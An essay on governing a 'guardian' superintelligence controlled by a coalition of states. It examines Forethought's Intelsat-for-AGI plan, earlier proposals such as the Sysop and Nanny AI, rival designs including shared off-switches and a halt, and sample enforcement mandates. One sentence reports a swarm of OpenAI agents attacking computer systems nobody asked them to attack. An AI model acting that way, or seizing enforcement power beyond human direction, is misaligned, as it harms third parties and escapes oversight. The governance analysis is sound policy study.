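# A Guardian AI Controlled by a Coalition of States: Excluded Nations and Members Who Defect

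## What a guardian AI run by a coalition would be

A guardian AI is a superintelligence whose one limited job is to prevent catastrophes such as a war between great powers, an engineered pandemic or the building of a dangerous rival AI. Unlike an early-warning system or an adviser, it could enforce its prohibitions. The idea goes back to about 2001, and most early proposals had the AI serve humanity as a whole. But a coalition of allied states might build, own and instruct a guardian, leaving every other state subject to its power without a vote.

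As of December 2026, no coalition-run guardian AI exists, only plans, and most of those are for a joint project to build advanced AI in general rather than a guardian. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes on how allied governments might run such a project, is among the more detailed. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the notes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications and does not currently plan to develop most of them further.

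### Superintelligence, weights and computing power

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. Definitions of AGI vary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a demanding one, which requires AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AGI could do AI research and so speed up the development of its successors. This feedback is usually called an intelligence explosion.

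A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. Running the model takes specialised chips in data centres with large supplies of electricity, and the number of chips limits how many copies can work at once and how fast. A state that stole a guardian's weights but owned few chips could run only a few slow copies, while the coalition could run many fast ones. Training a new model of the most advanced kind generally takes a large concentration of chips for weeks or months, so a training run is hard to hide, though perhaps not impossible.

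Control also depends on whose decisions the model treats as final, as well as on files and chips. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that any project to build AGI must choose a constitution for it, a written statement of how the model should behave. The most obvious course is to let the project's governing board settle anything the constitution leaves unclear and change the constitution itself. Whoever controls the board then controls the AI, and probably also the systems the AI goes on to build.

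### From the Sysop to the vulnerable world

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes an early version of the guardian called the "Sysop", short for system operator. The Sysop would be a superintelligence acting as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. The paper's glossary calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could do as they liked with what they owned. Someone who disliked interference might never notice the Sysop unless he tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, which the Sysop would prevent.

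Yudkowsky reached this position by asking what would happen if many communities each had a superintelligence of their own. If attack beats defence, sooner or later one of the AIs will be an aggressor and will overrun everyone who does not already have an impregnable defence. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new superintelligence had an independent one per cent chance of being an aggressor, the probability of at least one aggressor among a hundred would be about 63 per cent. If defence beats attack, a tyrant could torture a captive population behind defences that nobody outside can break. A single system underneath all the communities, a Sysop, would prevent both outcomes. He added that the reason for having a Sysop would disappear if someone showed that these dangers were unreal or that a Sysop would not help.

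Ten years later, Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest machine in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and it would restrain dangerous technology while people worked out what they wanted from superintelligence. Its built-in goals would include handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. They would also include a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he allowed for a Nanny that holds superintelligence back permanently as well as one that only delays it.

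According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. Goertzel disagreed. He thought that keeping goals fixed was a very large engineering job in a machine that does not radically rewrite itself, but a deep unsolved problem in one that does. His answer helps only while the machine's abilities stay modest, and a guardian strong enough to stop any rival state would have to be far more capable than that, even if its mandate were limited.

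Goertzel also partly agreed with critics who said that a Nanny would require a world government. He thought that either some party would have to install the Nanny without everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do. A coalition's guardian would combine the two routes, since the members would cooperate with each other and impose the guardian on everyone else.

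*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligence that quietly enforces a few background conditions and otherwise leaves people alone. All singletons can solve coordination problems that defeat independent states, especially arms races. The danger is that a bad singleton would harm the whole world at once, without the remedies available today when a single state goes bad: its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad.

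A coalition fits this definition awkwardly. Nine states with one guardian look like a single agency to outsiders, but their governments may disagree about what the guardian is for. Their highest-level decisions are only as unified as their voting rule makes them.

The best-known argument for concentrating so much power in one place is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups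 from doing things that almost everyone condemns, there is no dependable way to make states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

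Motives are hard to change on the scale required, so the remedy has to be preventive policing that stops nearly every plotter and global governance that can compel states. Some dangers require both. If one person with a laboratory could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single state that refused to monitor its laboratories, even for good reasons, would endanger all the others. A guardian AI would combine the policing and the governance in one machine.

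The argument does not depend on who holds the power. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower would in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. He also stresses that a surveillance and response system must be ready in advance, because it takes years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. An excluded state would therefore live permanently beside a power that could intervene, even if it never did. Bostrom leaves open whether such a system would be better on balance. One risk he lists is a single point of failure that a pernicious ideology or interest group might capture permanently.

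### Four possible masters

Since the case for prevention does not settle who should be in charge, a guardian could have very different masters.

| Master | Who gives the orders | Who is subject to them without a say |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Its government | All other states, and its own citizens if the government stops answering to them |
| A coalition | The member governments, under their voting rule | All non-members |
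| All states | A world body | No state, though a government may not represent its people |
| Humanity's considered wishes | Nobody directly; the AI works out what people would want | Nobody in principle; in practice everyone depends on whoever designs the procedure |

If one state controls the guardian AI, everything depends on its government staying what it was when it took control. A private company could control the AI instead, but Forethought thinks a company is the least likely to stay in charge, since its own government has far more force and can step in. Forethought prefers a coalition to a US-only project largely because several governments would constrain any one of them, which lowers the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. Each member would fear being disempowered by the others and so would demand checks. These checks protect the members from one another. Whether they also protect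 outsiders is a separate question, as is the charge that the arrangement is hegemony, meaning dominance by one state or bloc that sets the rules others live under.

If all states controlled the guardian AI, none would be excluded, though some could still be outvoted. Forethought doubts that this is feasible, because the United States would have to give up a great deal of power, and pressing for it might drive the US to go alone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents said rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a coalition. That is some reason to worry about a world vote, but the respondents were judging ways to govern their own countries, which may not predict how their delegates would vote on a guardian's mandate.

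Forethought also argues from numbers. Going from a single ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This argument has some force as a measure of how many moral outlooks feed into decisions, but very little as a measure of what excluded people lose. Roughly nine people in ten live outside the nine countries that Forethought proposes as founders, and for them the last factor of ten determines whether they have any say.

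The most ambitious approach would take control away from governments altogether. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together, and should act where those wishes agree. It would consider how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people toward a particular outcome, which suits a guardian. The programmers would get no larger vote than anyone else, but Yudkowsky concedes that they must choose the starting procedure, and that this choice has a large effect in practice. Some state or coalition would also probably have to build the AI,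 decide to have it follow humanity's wishes, and keep to that decision, so this approach does not fully replace control by governments.

### Two assumptions

The discussion below of coalitions and outsiders rests on two assumptions that Forethought makes explicit. One is that the guardian does what its controllers tell it. If this is false, who controls it hardly matters; as Yudkowsky put it, without a technical solution the intentions of the would-be designer are irrelevant to the outcome. The assumption also doesn't specify whose instructions the guardian follows when its controllers are several governments that disagree.

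The other assumption is that the guardian gives its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Forethought suggests this might involve quickly automating nearly the whole economy, disarming other militaries without bloodshed, and stopping rival projects by sabotage, persuasion or force, though it calls this speculative. The size of the advantage would depend on how fast the intelligence explosion runs, how long it lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. With a smaller lead, other states could still bargain by threatening war or by withholding parts essential to chip factories.

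Even if the advantage does arrive, it would take time, and other governments could see it coming while they were still able to act. Forethought expects that the prospect of a de facto world government would tempt some of them to steal the weights, cut corners on safety in a rival project, or strike the data centres.

### Nine states and a tenth

Suppose the nine founders on Forethought's list (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) jointly own a guardian AI. Half of its data centres are in the United States, and the rest are spread across other founding countries. The United States also has just over half of the votes, as in Forethought's plan modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The mandate forbids anyone else to train a superintelligence. One day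 the guardian detects what appears to be a secret training run in a tenth state, where front companies have bought chips and a power station is supplying a site with no visible industry.

The tenth state never signed the mandate. It may say that the site does weather forecasting. It can't inspect the guardian's evidence, and the nine can't inspect the site without its consent or an intrusion. Perhaps it began the training run because it did not want to live at the coalition's mercy. If the guardian sabotages the chips, the tenth state learns that nothing on its territory is safe from nine foreign governments. It could spread its next training run across several sites, seek allies among the other excluded states, or decide to attack while an attack can still succeed. A promise from the nine to do no more than stop the training run would help only if the tenth state had reason to believe it.

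Meanwhile, the guardian is inside the tenth state's networks, and the leading member notices that they hold other useful information. Its trade ministry would like to see the tenth state's negotiating position, and its intelligence service would like a list of agents. Neither request is related to preventing a catastrophe, and the other eight members might never hear of them. This is redirection, one member's use of the common guardian for its own ends. A subtler form would be for the leading member to get an ordinary commercial rival's AI project classified as dangerous.

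Then suppose Germany, which has factories in the tenth state and soldiers within range of that state's missiles, votes against the sabotage and loses. It joined the coalition for protection and now faces retaliation for an act it opposed, so it gives notice that it is leaving. Germany hosts some of the guardian's data centres, and some of its officials know how the guardian works and where it is weak. The eight remaining members have to decide whether Germany may keep the chips or any part of the weights, and whether the guardian should start monitoring Germany as it monitors the tenth state.

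## Proposals for a joint advanced-AI project among allied democracies

The founders, vote shares and data-centre rule in that example come from "Intelsat for AGI", a plan that Forethought published in January 2026 with a draft treaty in plain English. The plan describes an international AGI project, which several governments would sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, but included them so that others could judge whether such a project is workable, and so that a developed plan would exist if an event suddenly changed political opinion. Under rival designs, control would go to a company, a wider group of states, or the United States and China together, and few of these designs would produce a guardian AI.

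### Intelsat for AGI

Five of the nine founders are the English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance, so they already have rules for handling one another's secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry, which gives them bargaining power. Forethought admits that the list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a real say.

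Taiwan's chip industry gives it a better claim to be a founder than most of the nine. Forethought leaves it out to improve the chance that China will join. China is not a founder either, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse. Both could buy in later as non-founding members, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei. The drawback of excluding Taiwan is that the project would depend on chips from a place with no founding vote, and the founders would have to persuade Taiwan to stop selling to any state that breaks the project's rules. It is also far from clear that leaving Taiwan out would win over China, since the United States would still hold 52 per cent of the equity.

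The other eight founders together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to all countries "in good standing", half in equal shares per country and half by population. The project sells the last 23 per cent in stages to later members, including companies, to finance successive training runs. Only countries vote, and only those with more than 1 per cent of the investment sit on the board of governors. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would probably hold too little for a seat.

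Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main version of the plan, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. In the draft treaty, the major decisions include the choice of company, deployment, release of the weights, the standing of non-members, enforcement of the project's rules, and constraints on the AI's constitution. One such constraint should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

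How much the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on which shares count. If every share counts, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points. Until the project sells shares, these can come only from the other founders, who hold 15 points between them, so any founder with more than about a third of a point could block a major decision. If only the founders' 67 points count, the United States has 78 per cent of the vote and could pass everything alone. The separate rule about founders would then be the only restraint, and the draft treaty omits it. With that rule, the United States needs five of the other eight founders, so the allies can block a major decision together. They can't pass one against American wishes, because no majority is possible without the United States.

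Enforcement is the most important of the major decisions for a guardian. If the board votes on each case, at least six governments must approve every act of sabotage. If it instead votes once on standing instructions for the guardian to apply, the allies exercise most of their influence in that vote.

Members also agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the joint project unless the project approves the training run and can check that the model won't be able to automate much of AI research. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the largest runs at that time at about 10²⁶ FLOP and thought that 2 × 10²⁹, 200 times the limit, would be possible by 2030. The project can change the limit, and would probably have to lower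 it over time, because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

A state that stays out is in good standing if it respects the limit and commits no cyberattack or other aggression against members. It then receives a fraction of the profits, a fair share of newly valuable resources and cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and it can trade in AI products. Members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A state that joins also gets a vote, profits in proportion to its investment and the right to buy the most advanced chips. A state that loses its good standing loses these benefits and all AI-related trade.

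A guardian that sabotaged a state's secret training run would break the promise about sovereignty if the state was still in good standing. The members would first have to vote that the state had lost its standing. They might be unwilling to publish the evidence for this, and the vote could warn the state.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres, including the half on US territory. Each state would also hold an encrypted part of the model weights, if the technology allows it. Both measures would guard against an American takeover.

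Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. That should put the project far enough ahead to slow down or stop for a few months at dangerous points. Forethought estimates that the largest run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Governments might balk at ten times that, so the scale-up would ideally start fairly soon. Forethought acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over the pace. The trade is risky because the acceleration is certain and comes first, while the later pauses depend on a board in which one state has most of the votes.

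The whole arrangement is provisional. The draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI.

### The satellite precedent

Intelsat, the model for this plan, was a product of the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The report he received recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network. In August 1962 Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to build the network with other countries. The project then moved quickly, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964, and Intelsat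 launched its first satellite in April 1965. It had global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Votes in Intelsat depended on use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a cap on the votes of new members guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. If 60 days passed without agreement on matters such as budgets, contracts and launches, the United States needed only another 8.5 per cent. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

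The interim agreements also obliged the United States to convene talks on a permanent settlement. These began in 1969, and the definitive agreements opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, regardless of how much the country used the system. They also moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition until 1979, and created a procedure for members that wanted separate systems. This is the strongest historical support for the AGI plan, because a leading power kept its promise to negotiate away its majority.

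The reasons it did so may not carry over to AGI. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. European governments accepted limited influence at first in exchange for a later negotiation, when they would be stronger, and the United States cared most about the early technical choices. With AGI, the American lead might grow instead, and Forethought notes that this could make the United States less willing to make such a trade. The permanent settlement could also come as late as five years after AGI, when the project may already have superintelligence and the leading member may need nothing from the others. Members would have to hold a conference on the settlement, but they wouldn't have to reach an agreement.

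Satellites also gave their owners no power over non-members. A country outside Intelsat could lay cables, go without, or launch its own satellites, as the Soviet Union did when it set up a small rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat could not stop this and had little reason to try. It faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and became a private company in 2001. If Intelsat's leading member had behaved badly, its partners and customers could eventually have switched to a competitor. The AGI plan forbids this kind of competition at the most advanced level, so states that dislike how the project behaves would have no alternative.

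Intelsat also doesn't show that allies can gain a share of control by bargaining. The United States committed to a joint system without consulting its allies or facing substantial pressure from them. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. The United States shared control because it wanted to win over developing countries, and a network imposed by one state would have defeated that purpose. It also needed ground stations on foreign soil and radio frequencies, which an international body allocated by one vote per country. Armed forces built separate classified systems, so states could share the civilian system without sharing the military ones, but a guardian has no civilian part to share. Forethought concedes that military importance makes an AGI project harder, though it thinks the Intelsat model could still work if full access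 to the technology were limited to a few trusted allies.

### The case for a coalition, and whether the United States would join

Forethought argues that most of the benefit of a joint project comes from its monopoly on AGI development, which makes pauses possible, and from its safeguard against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. A project run by the United States alone could have the monopoly but lack this safeguard. A coalition would also be more legitimate, more likely to share benefits formally, and perhaps further ahead of competitors because its members pool their resources. But more bureaucracy could let competitors catch up or lead to clumsy handling of a dangerous AI, and more participants would make secrets harder to keep.

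The comparison with private companies is less favourable to a joint project. A government-backed monopoly would reduce racing and could protect model weights better than a company could, but it would concentrate power and probably slow innovation. Forethought's main hesitations about a joint project come from this comparison. It worries that the arrangement would be very unusual, that governments would make bad decisions, and that power would be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development.

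A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than a coalition and more likely to include China, which would make a race or a war less likely. Forethought still prefers the coalition because it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian states and can't be deadlocked in the Security Council. The United States made the same choice about satellites in 1962. Within a month of creating COMSAT, it had decided to keep the UN out of the negotiations because it feared Soviet delay and a rule of one vote per country. These are good reasons for a founder, but an excluded state would value a vote more than speed.

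The main argument that the United States might agree is that it would give up little. Other countries would get meaningful influence over only a few decisions, and the United States would run the project day to day. In return it would get help with the cost, first claim on the best chips, and foreign researchers who might otherwise refuse to build something that left their own countries powerless. Allies could also threaten to withhold chips or the Dutch lithography machines that print the circuits on them, to sell these to China instead, to forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or to start a rival "Airbus for AGI". Some states might even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

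Forethought grants that much of this is far outside what governments would consider today. It thinks the threats would become more plausible if governments expected an intelligence explosion, because each would then fear total disempowerment. But it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable in importance to electricity or the internet. If they did come to expect superintelligence, they would have more reason to fear their allies' reactions but also more reason to want sole control, so the effect on their choice is unclear.

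The allies' supply of chips is their strongest source of leverage, but that leverage will weaken once the United States has enough chips or can make its own. A deal is therefore most plausible early, before the American government is sure how much it would be conceding. The other democracies would also do better to form a bloc before negotiating, as Forethought recommends and as the Europeans did in the satellite talks.

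### An inspection regime first, or a company that anyone can buy into

Belfield proposes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership, a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies. It would supplement national rules for large training runs, an international agency that checks those rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow depending on the results, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by a large technology company.

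An excluded state would have more freedom under this design than under Intelsat for AGI. It could keep its access to advanced chips, and even train large models, if it accepted inspection. Belfield allows years or decades for the scheme, which depends on the continued need for enormous amounts of computing. The chip supply chain is easy to monitor at present because many of its steps have only one to three companies, while the internationally controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

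Another design, open global investment, involves no joint government project. One or more companies would build AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to foreign governments, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. The host state, most likely the United States, would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell. Unlike a new treaty organisation, this design could rely under pressure on property law, which already exists and which powerful people in many countries would have a personal interest in upholding.

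Ownership would also be somewhat wider than in an American state project. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score about 0.96. The gap is small, and the index doesn't measure who can use the AI against whom. Foreign shareholders would receive dividends and could vote, but the host government could still decide which AI services the company may export. China would therefore have good reason to continue its own project even if it had invested heavily in the American one.

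### A coalition of democracies without a joint project

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for a coalition of democracies since 2024, when he called it an "entente". His fuller version, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), proposed that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other with AI. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs. They would not share an AI or vote jointly over one.

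The coalition would try to make membership as attractive as possible and make the disadvantages of staying out clear, ideally until the whole world joined. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Outsiders would therefore have much the same reasons for fear as under a joint project, but they would face several separately controlled AIs instead of one and would have no treaty organisation to complain to.

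By September, Amodei (2026) was more concerned with the pace of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that progress had become dangerously fast because AI was increasingly building its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

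In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the third step as coordinating with China on AI safety while the United States maintains its export controls. He rejected a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These aims are hard to combine. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. By November the two countries had gone no further than taking steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

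### Shared off-switches, or a halt

A design called multi-sovereign deterrence starts from countries that aren't leading in AI, such as France, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing at a few sites, develop safe AI there and monitor how states used it. The organisation could itself use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences against its dangers.

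Member states would hold remote off-switches, and a minority of perhaps 30 per cent could use them. The low threshold should make it hard for a group of states to shield a dangerous project, though it would also let a minority interrupt a harmless one. As a last resort, a single state could attack a data centre, and the organisation would choose remote sites to limit casualties. This arrangement would spread the power to stop the AI far more widely than Intelsat for AGI would.

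To create the joint organisation, willing European states would form an open coalition and announce in advance which AI developments might lead them to intervene. This would be difficult for states with little computing power of their own, because they would have to get the United States to place most of its advanced chips under an organisation it doesn't control. That is a much larger concession than sharing a few decisions, as in Forethought's plan. The announcements might instead convince the United States that its data centres need better protection.

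The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants nobody to build superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition under an Executive Council, beginning with just the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these could make small training runs dangerous. The halt might last for decades.

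The agreement must extend beyond its two leaders, the United States and China, because a pause by them alone would gain too little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to join because of the two countries' influence, with sanctions for the reluctant and, if necessary, disruption of any project that continues. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable.

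### Which designs would produce a guardian

The designs differ most in what the coalition, or the company, would have at the end.

| Design | Who controls the most advanced AI | What happens to outside projects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders and later members, with a US majority | Above 10²⁷ FLOP, the state loses benefits and AI trade | A superintelligence that members could turn into a guardian |
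| Allied Public-Private Partnership | The United States, allies and companies | States without certified rules get no advanced chips | A joint product, protected by controls on chips |
| Open global investment | One or more companies, under the host state's law | The host state decides | A product |
| Coalition of democracies | Companies and governments in each member state | Adversaries get no advanced chips | Separate products and allied military AI |
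| Multi-sovereign deterrence | An international organisation, with off-switches for its members | Members cut off computing power or, in extreme cases, attack | A guardian's work, divided between an organisation and its member states |
| US–China halt | Nobody builds it | Sanctions, then disruption | A ban |

Intelsat for AGI comes closest to the guardian defined earlier. Its members would own a superintelligence, have a rule against large training runs outside the project, and be able to vote on enforcement. To turn it into a guardian, they would only have to let the AI do the enforcing. The promise to respect sovereignty would offer little protection to a state the members had declared in bad standing.

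The halt shares the guardian's main prohibition but relies on inspectors and governments to enforce it. States outside the Executive Council would still live under rules written mainly by two powers. Unlike the members of a guardian coalition, those two powers would also give up the technology they denied to everyone else.

The other designs are meant to produce only a product, but a fast intelligence explosion could give the owner of the best model a decisive strategic advantage. The owner would then have a guardian's power with no written limits on its use, so even a coalition that wants only a product has reason to agree on a mandate before starting work.

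## Collective defense and collective security as mandates for the guardian

A mandate must specify whom the guardian protects, whom it may act against, and who decides whether it acts. Governments have long experience with two kinds of promise that could serve as models. In collective defense, the members of a group promise to defend one another against outsiders. In collective security, they promise to act against any aggressor, including a fellow member.

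The political scientist Arnold Wolfers distinguished collective defense from collective security in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962). States that practise collective defense usually have a particular enemy in mind, even if their treaty doesn't name it. Collective security commits them to act against any country that commits aggression, even a friend. Inis Claude, another political scientist, described the aggressor and the victim as anonymous, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. According to peixian's reading notes (*Claude*), he thought collective security needs universal membership and several great powers of about equal strength. A nine-member coalition in which one state has most of the votes would meet neither condition.

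Kolb (2007) argues in *The Eternal Problem of Collective Security* that collective security also needs a single body whose decisions bind everyone. The League of Nations lost this early on, when its members resolved that each would judge for itself whether another had broken the rules. After that, a government that didn't want to impose sanctions could decline to find a violation.

Lagon's *The Illusions of Collective Security* divides collective defense into two types, depending on whether the members have identified their enemy. NATO knew its enemy during the Cold War. A guardian's coalition probably could not identify one, since it wouldn't know which outsider might try to build a rival AI. Lagon thinks that alliances against a known enemy work best and collective security worst. The record fits this ranking, but the comparison is uneven because the League and the United Nations took on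 a much harder job than NATO did.

People often confuse collective defense with collective security. *Collective Security* (1954) noted that the term "collective security" originally meant a system like the League of Nations but had recently come to include NATO. A coalition could likewise present its guardian as a collective security system while using it only against outsiders.

### Article 5 and the UN Charter

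The best-known collective-defense promise is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding document. The main collective-security provisions in force are in the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and under Article 42 it can order military action. Article 51 preserves states' right to defend themselves and each other against an armed attack until the Council has acted.

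| | Article 5 | Articles 39, 42 and 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | NATO members, within a defined area | In principle, every state |
| Who may be named an aggressor | Whoever makes an armed attack on a member | Any state |
| Who decides | Each member chooses the action "it deems necessary" | The Security Council; until it acts, the victim and its helpers |
| Are members covered as aggressors? | The wording doesn't exclude them, but there is no procedure | Yes, though five of them can veto any action |

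Kissinger argues in *Diplomacy* that an alliance creates a more predictable obligation than collective security, which leaves states to interpret each situation as it arises. If so, a collective-defense mandate should be easier to turn into instructions for an AI. But NATO's Article 5 still lets each member decide how to respond to an attack, so an ally that sends only blankets has arguably complied. Governments accepted the promise partly because it left them this freedom, and a guardian's instructions would have to replace it with a definite response.

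The Charter's phrase "threat to the peace" is even vaguer. Kolb recounts that in the 1990s the Security Council applied it to a civil war in Liberia, the collapse of the state in Somalia and an oppressive government in Haiti. These decisions may all have been good, but a guardian with the same phrase in its mandate could intervene almost anywhere if its owners voted for it.

The UN's founders also wanted the Security Council to have its own forces. Under Article 43, members are supposed to make troops available in advance, but they have never done so. In Kolb's view, governments considered it too dangerous to their sovereignty to turn the UN into a military power. When Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali raised the matter in 1992, the great powers quickly told him to drop it. A guardian would be a far stronger version of the force that governments refused to create. The coalition would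 presumably be less worried because it would control the guardian, but other states would not have that reassurance.

### Two sample mandates and four cases

A coalition that wanted a collective-defense guardian might adopt this mandate:

> An armed attack on one member is an attack on all. The guardian shall stop any such attack, and may act early if one is imminent. An outsider that tries to build a superintelligence counts as preparing an attack. The guardian shall use force only against outsiders. The members vote on whether an attack has occurred or is imminent. If there is no time for a vote, the guardian decides and reports to the members afterwards.

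A collective-security version might be:

> No state may attack another state or build a superintelligence of its own. The guardian shall stop any state that does either, member or not, and protect the victim. The members vote on who has broken this rule, and no state votes on its own case. A victim may defend itself until the guardian acts.

Even the second mandate falls short of collective security as Claude understood it, since outsiders must obey the rule but have no vote on who has broken it. The two mandates would have these results:

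| Case | Collective defense | Collective security |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider attacks a member | The guardian stops the outsider | The guardian stops the outsider, unless the member attacked first |
| A member attacks an outsider | No instruction, until the outsider hits back | The guardian stops the member |
| Two outsiders fight | No instruction | The guardian stops whichever one the members name as the aggressor |
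| A member secretly trains a rival AI | No instruction, and no force allowed | The guardian stops the member, if the others vote for it |

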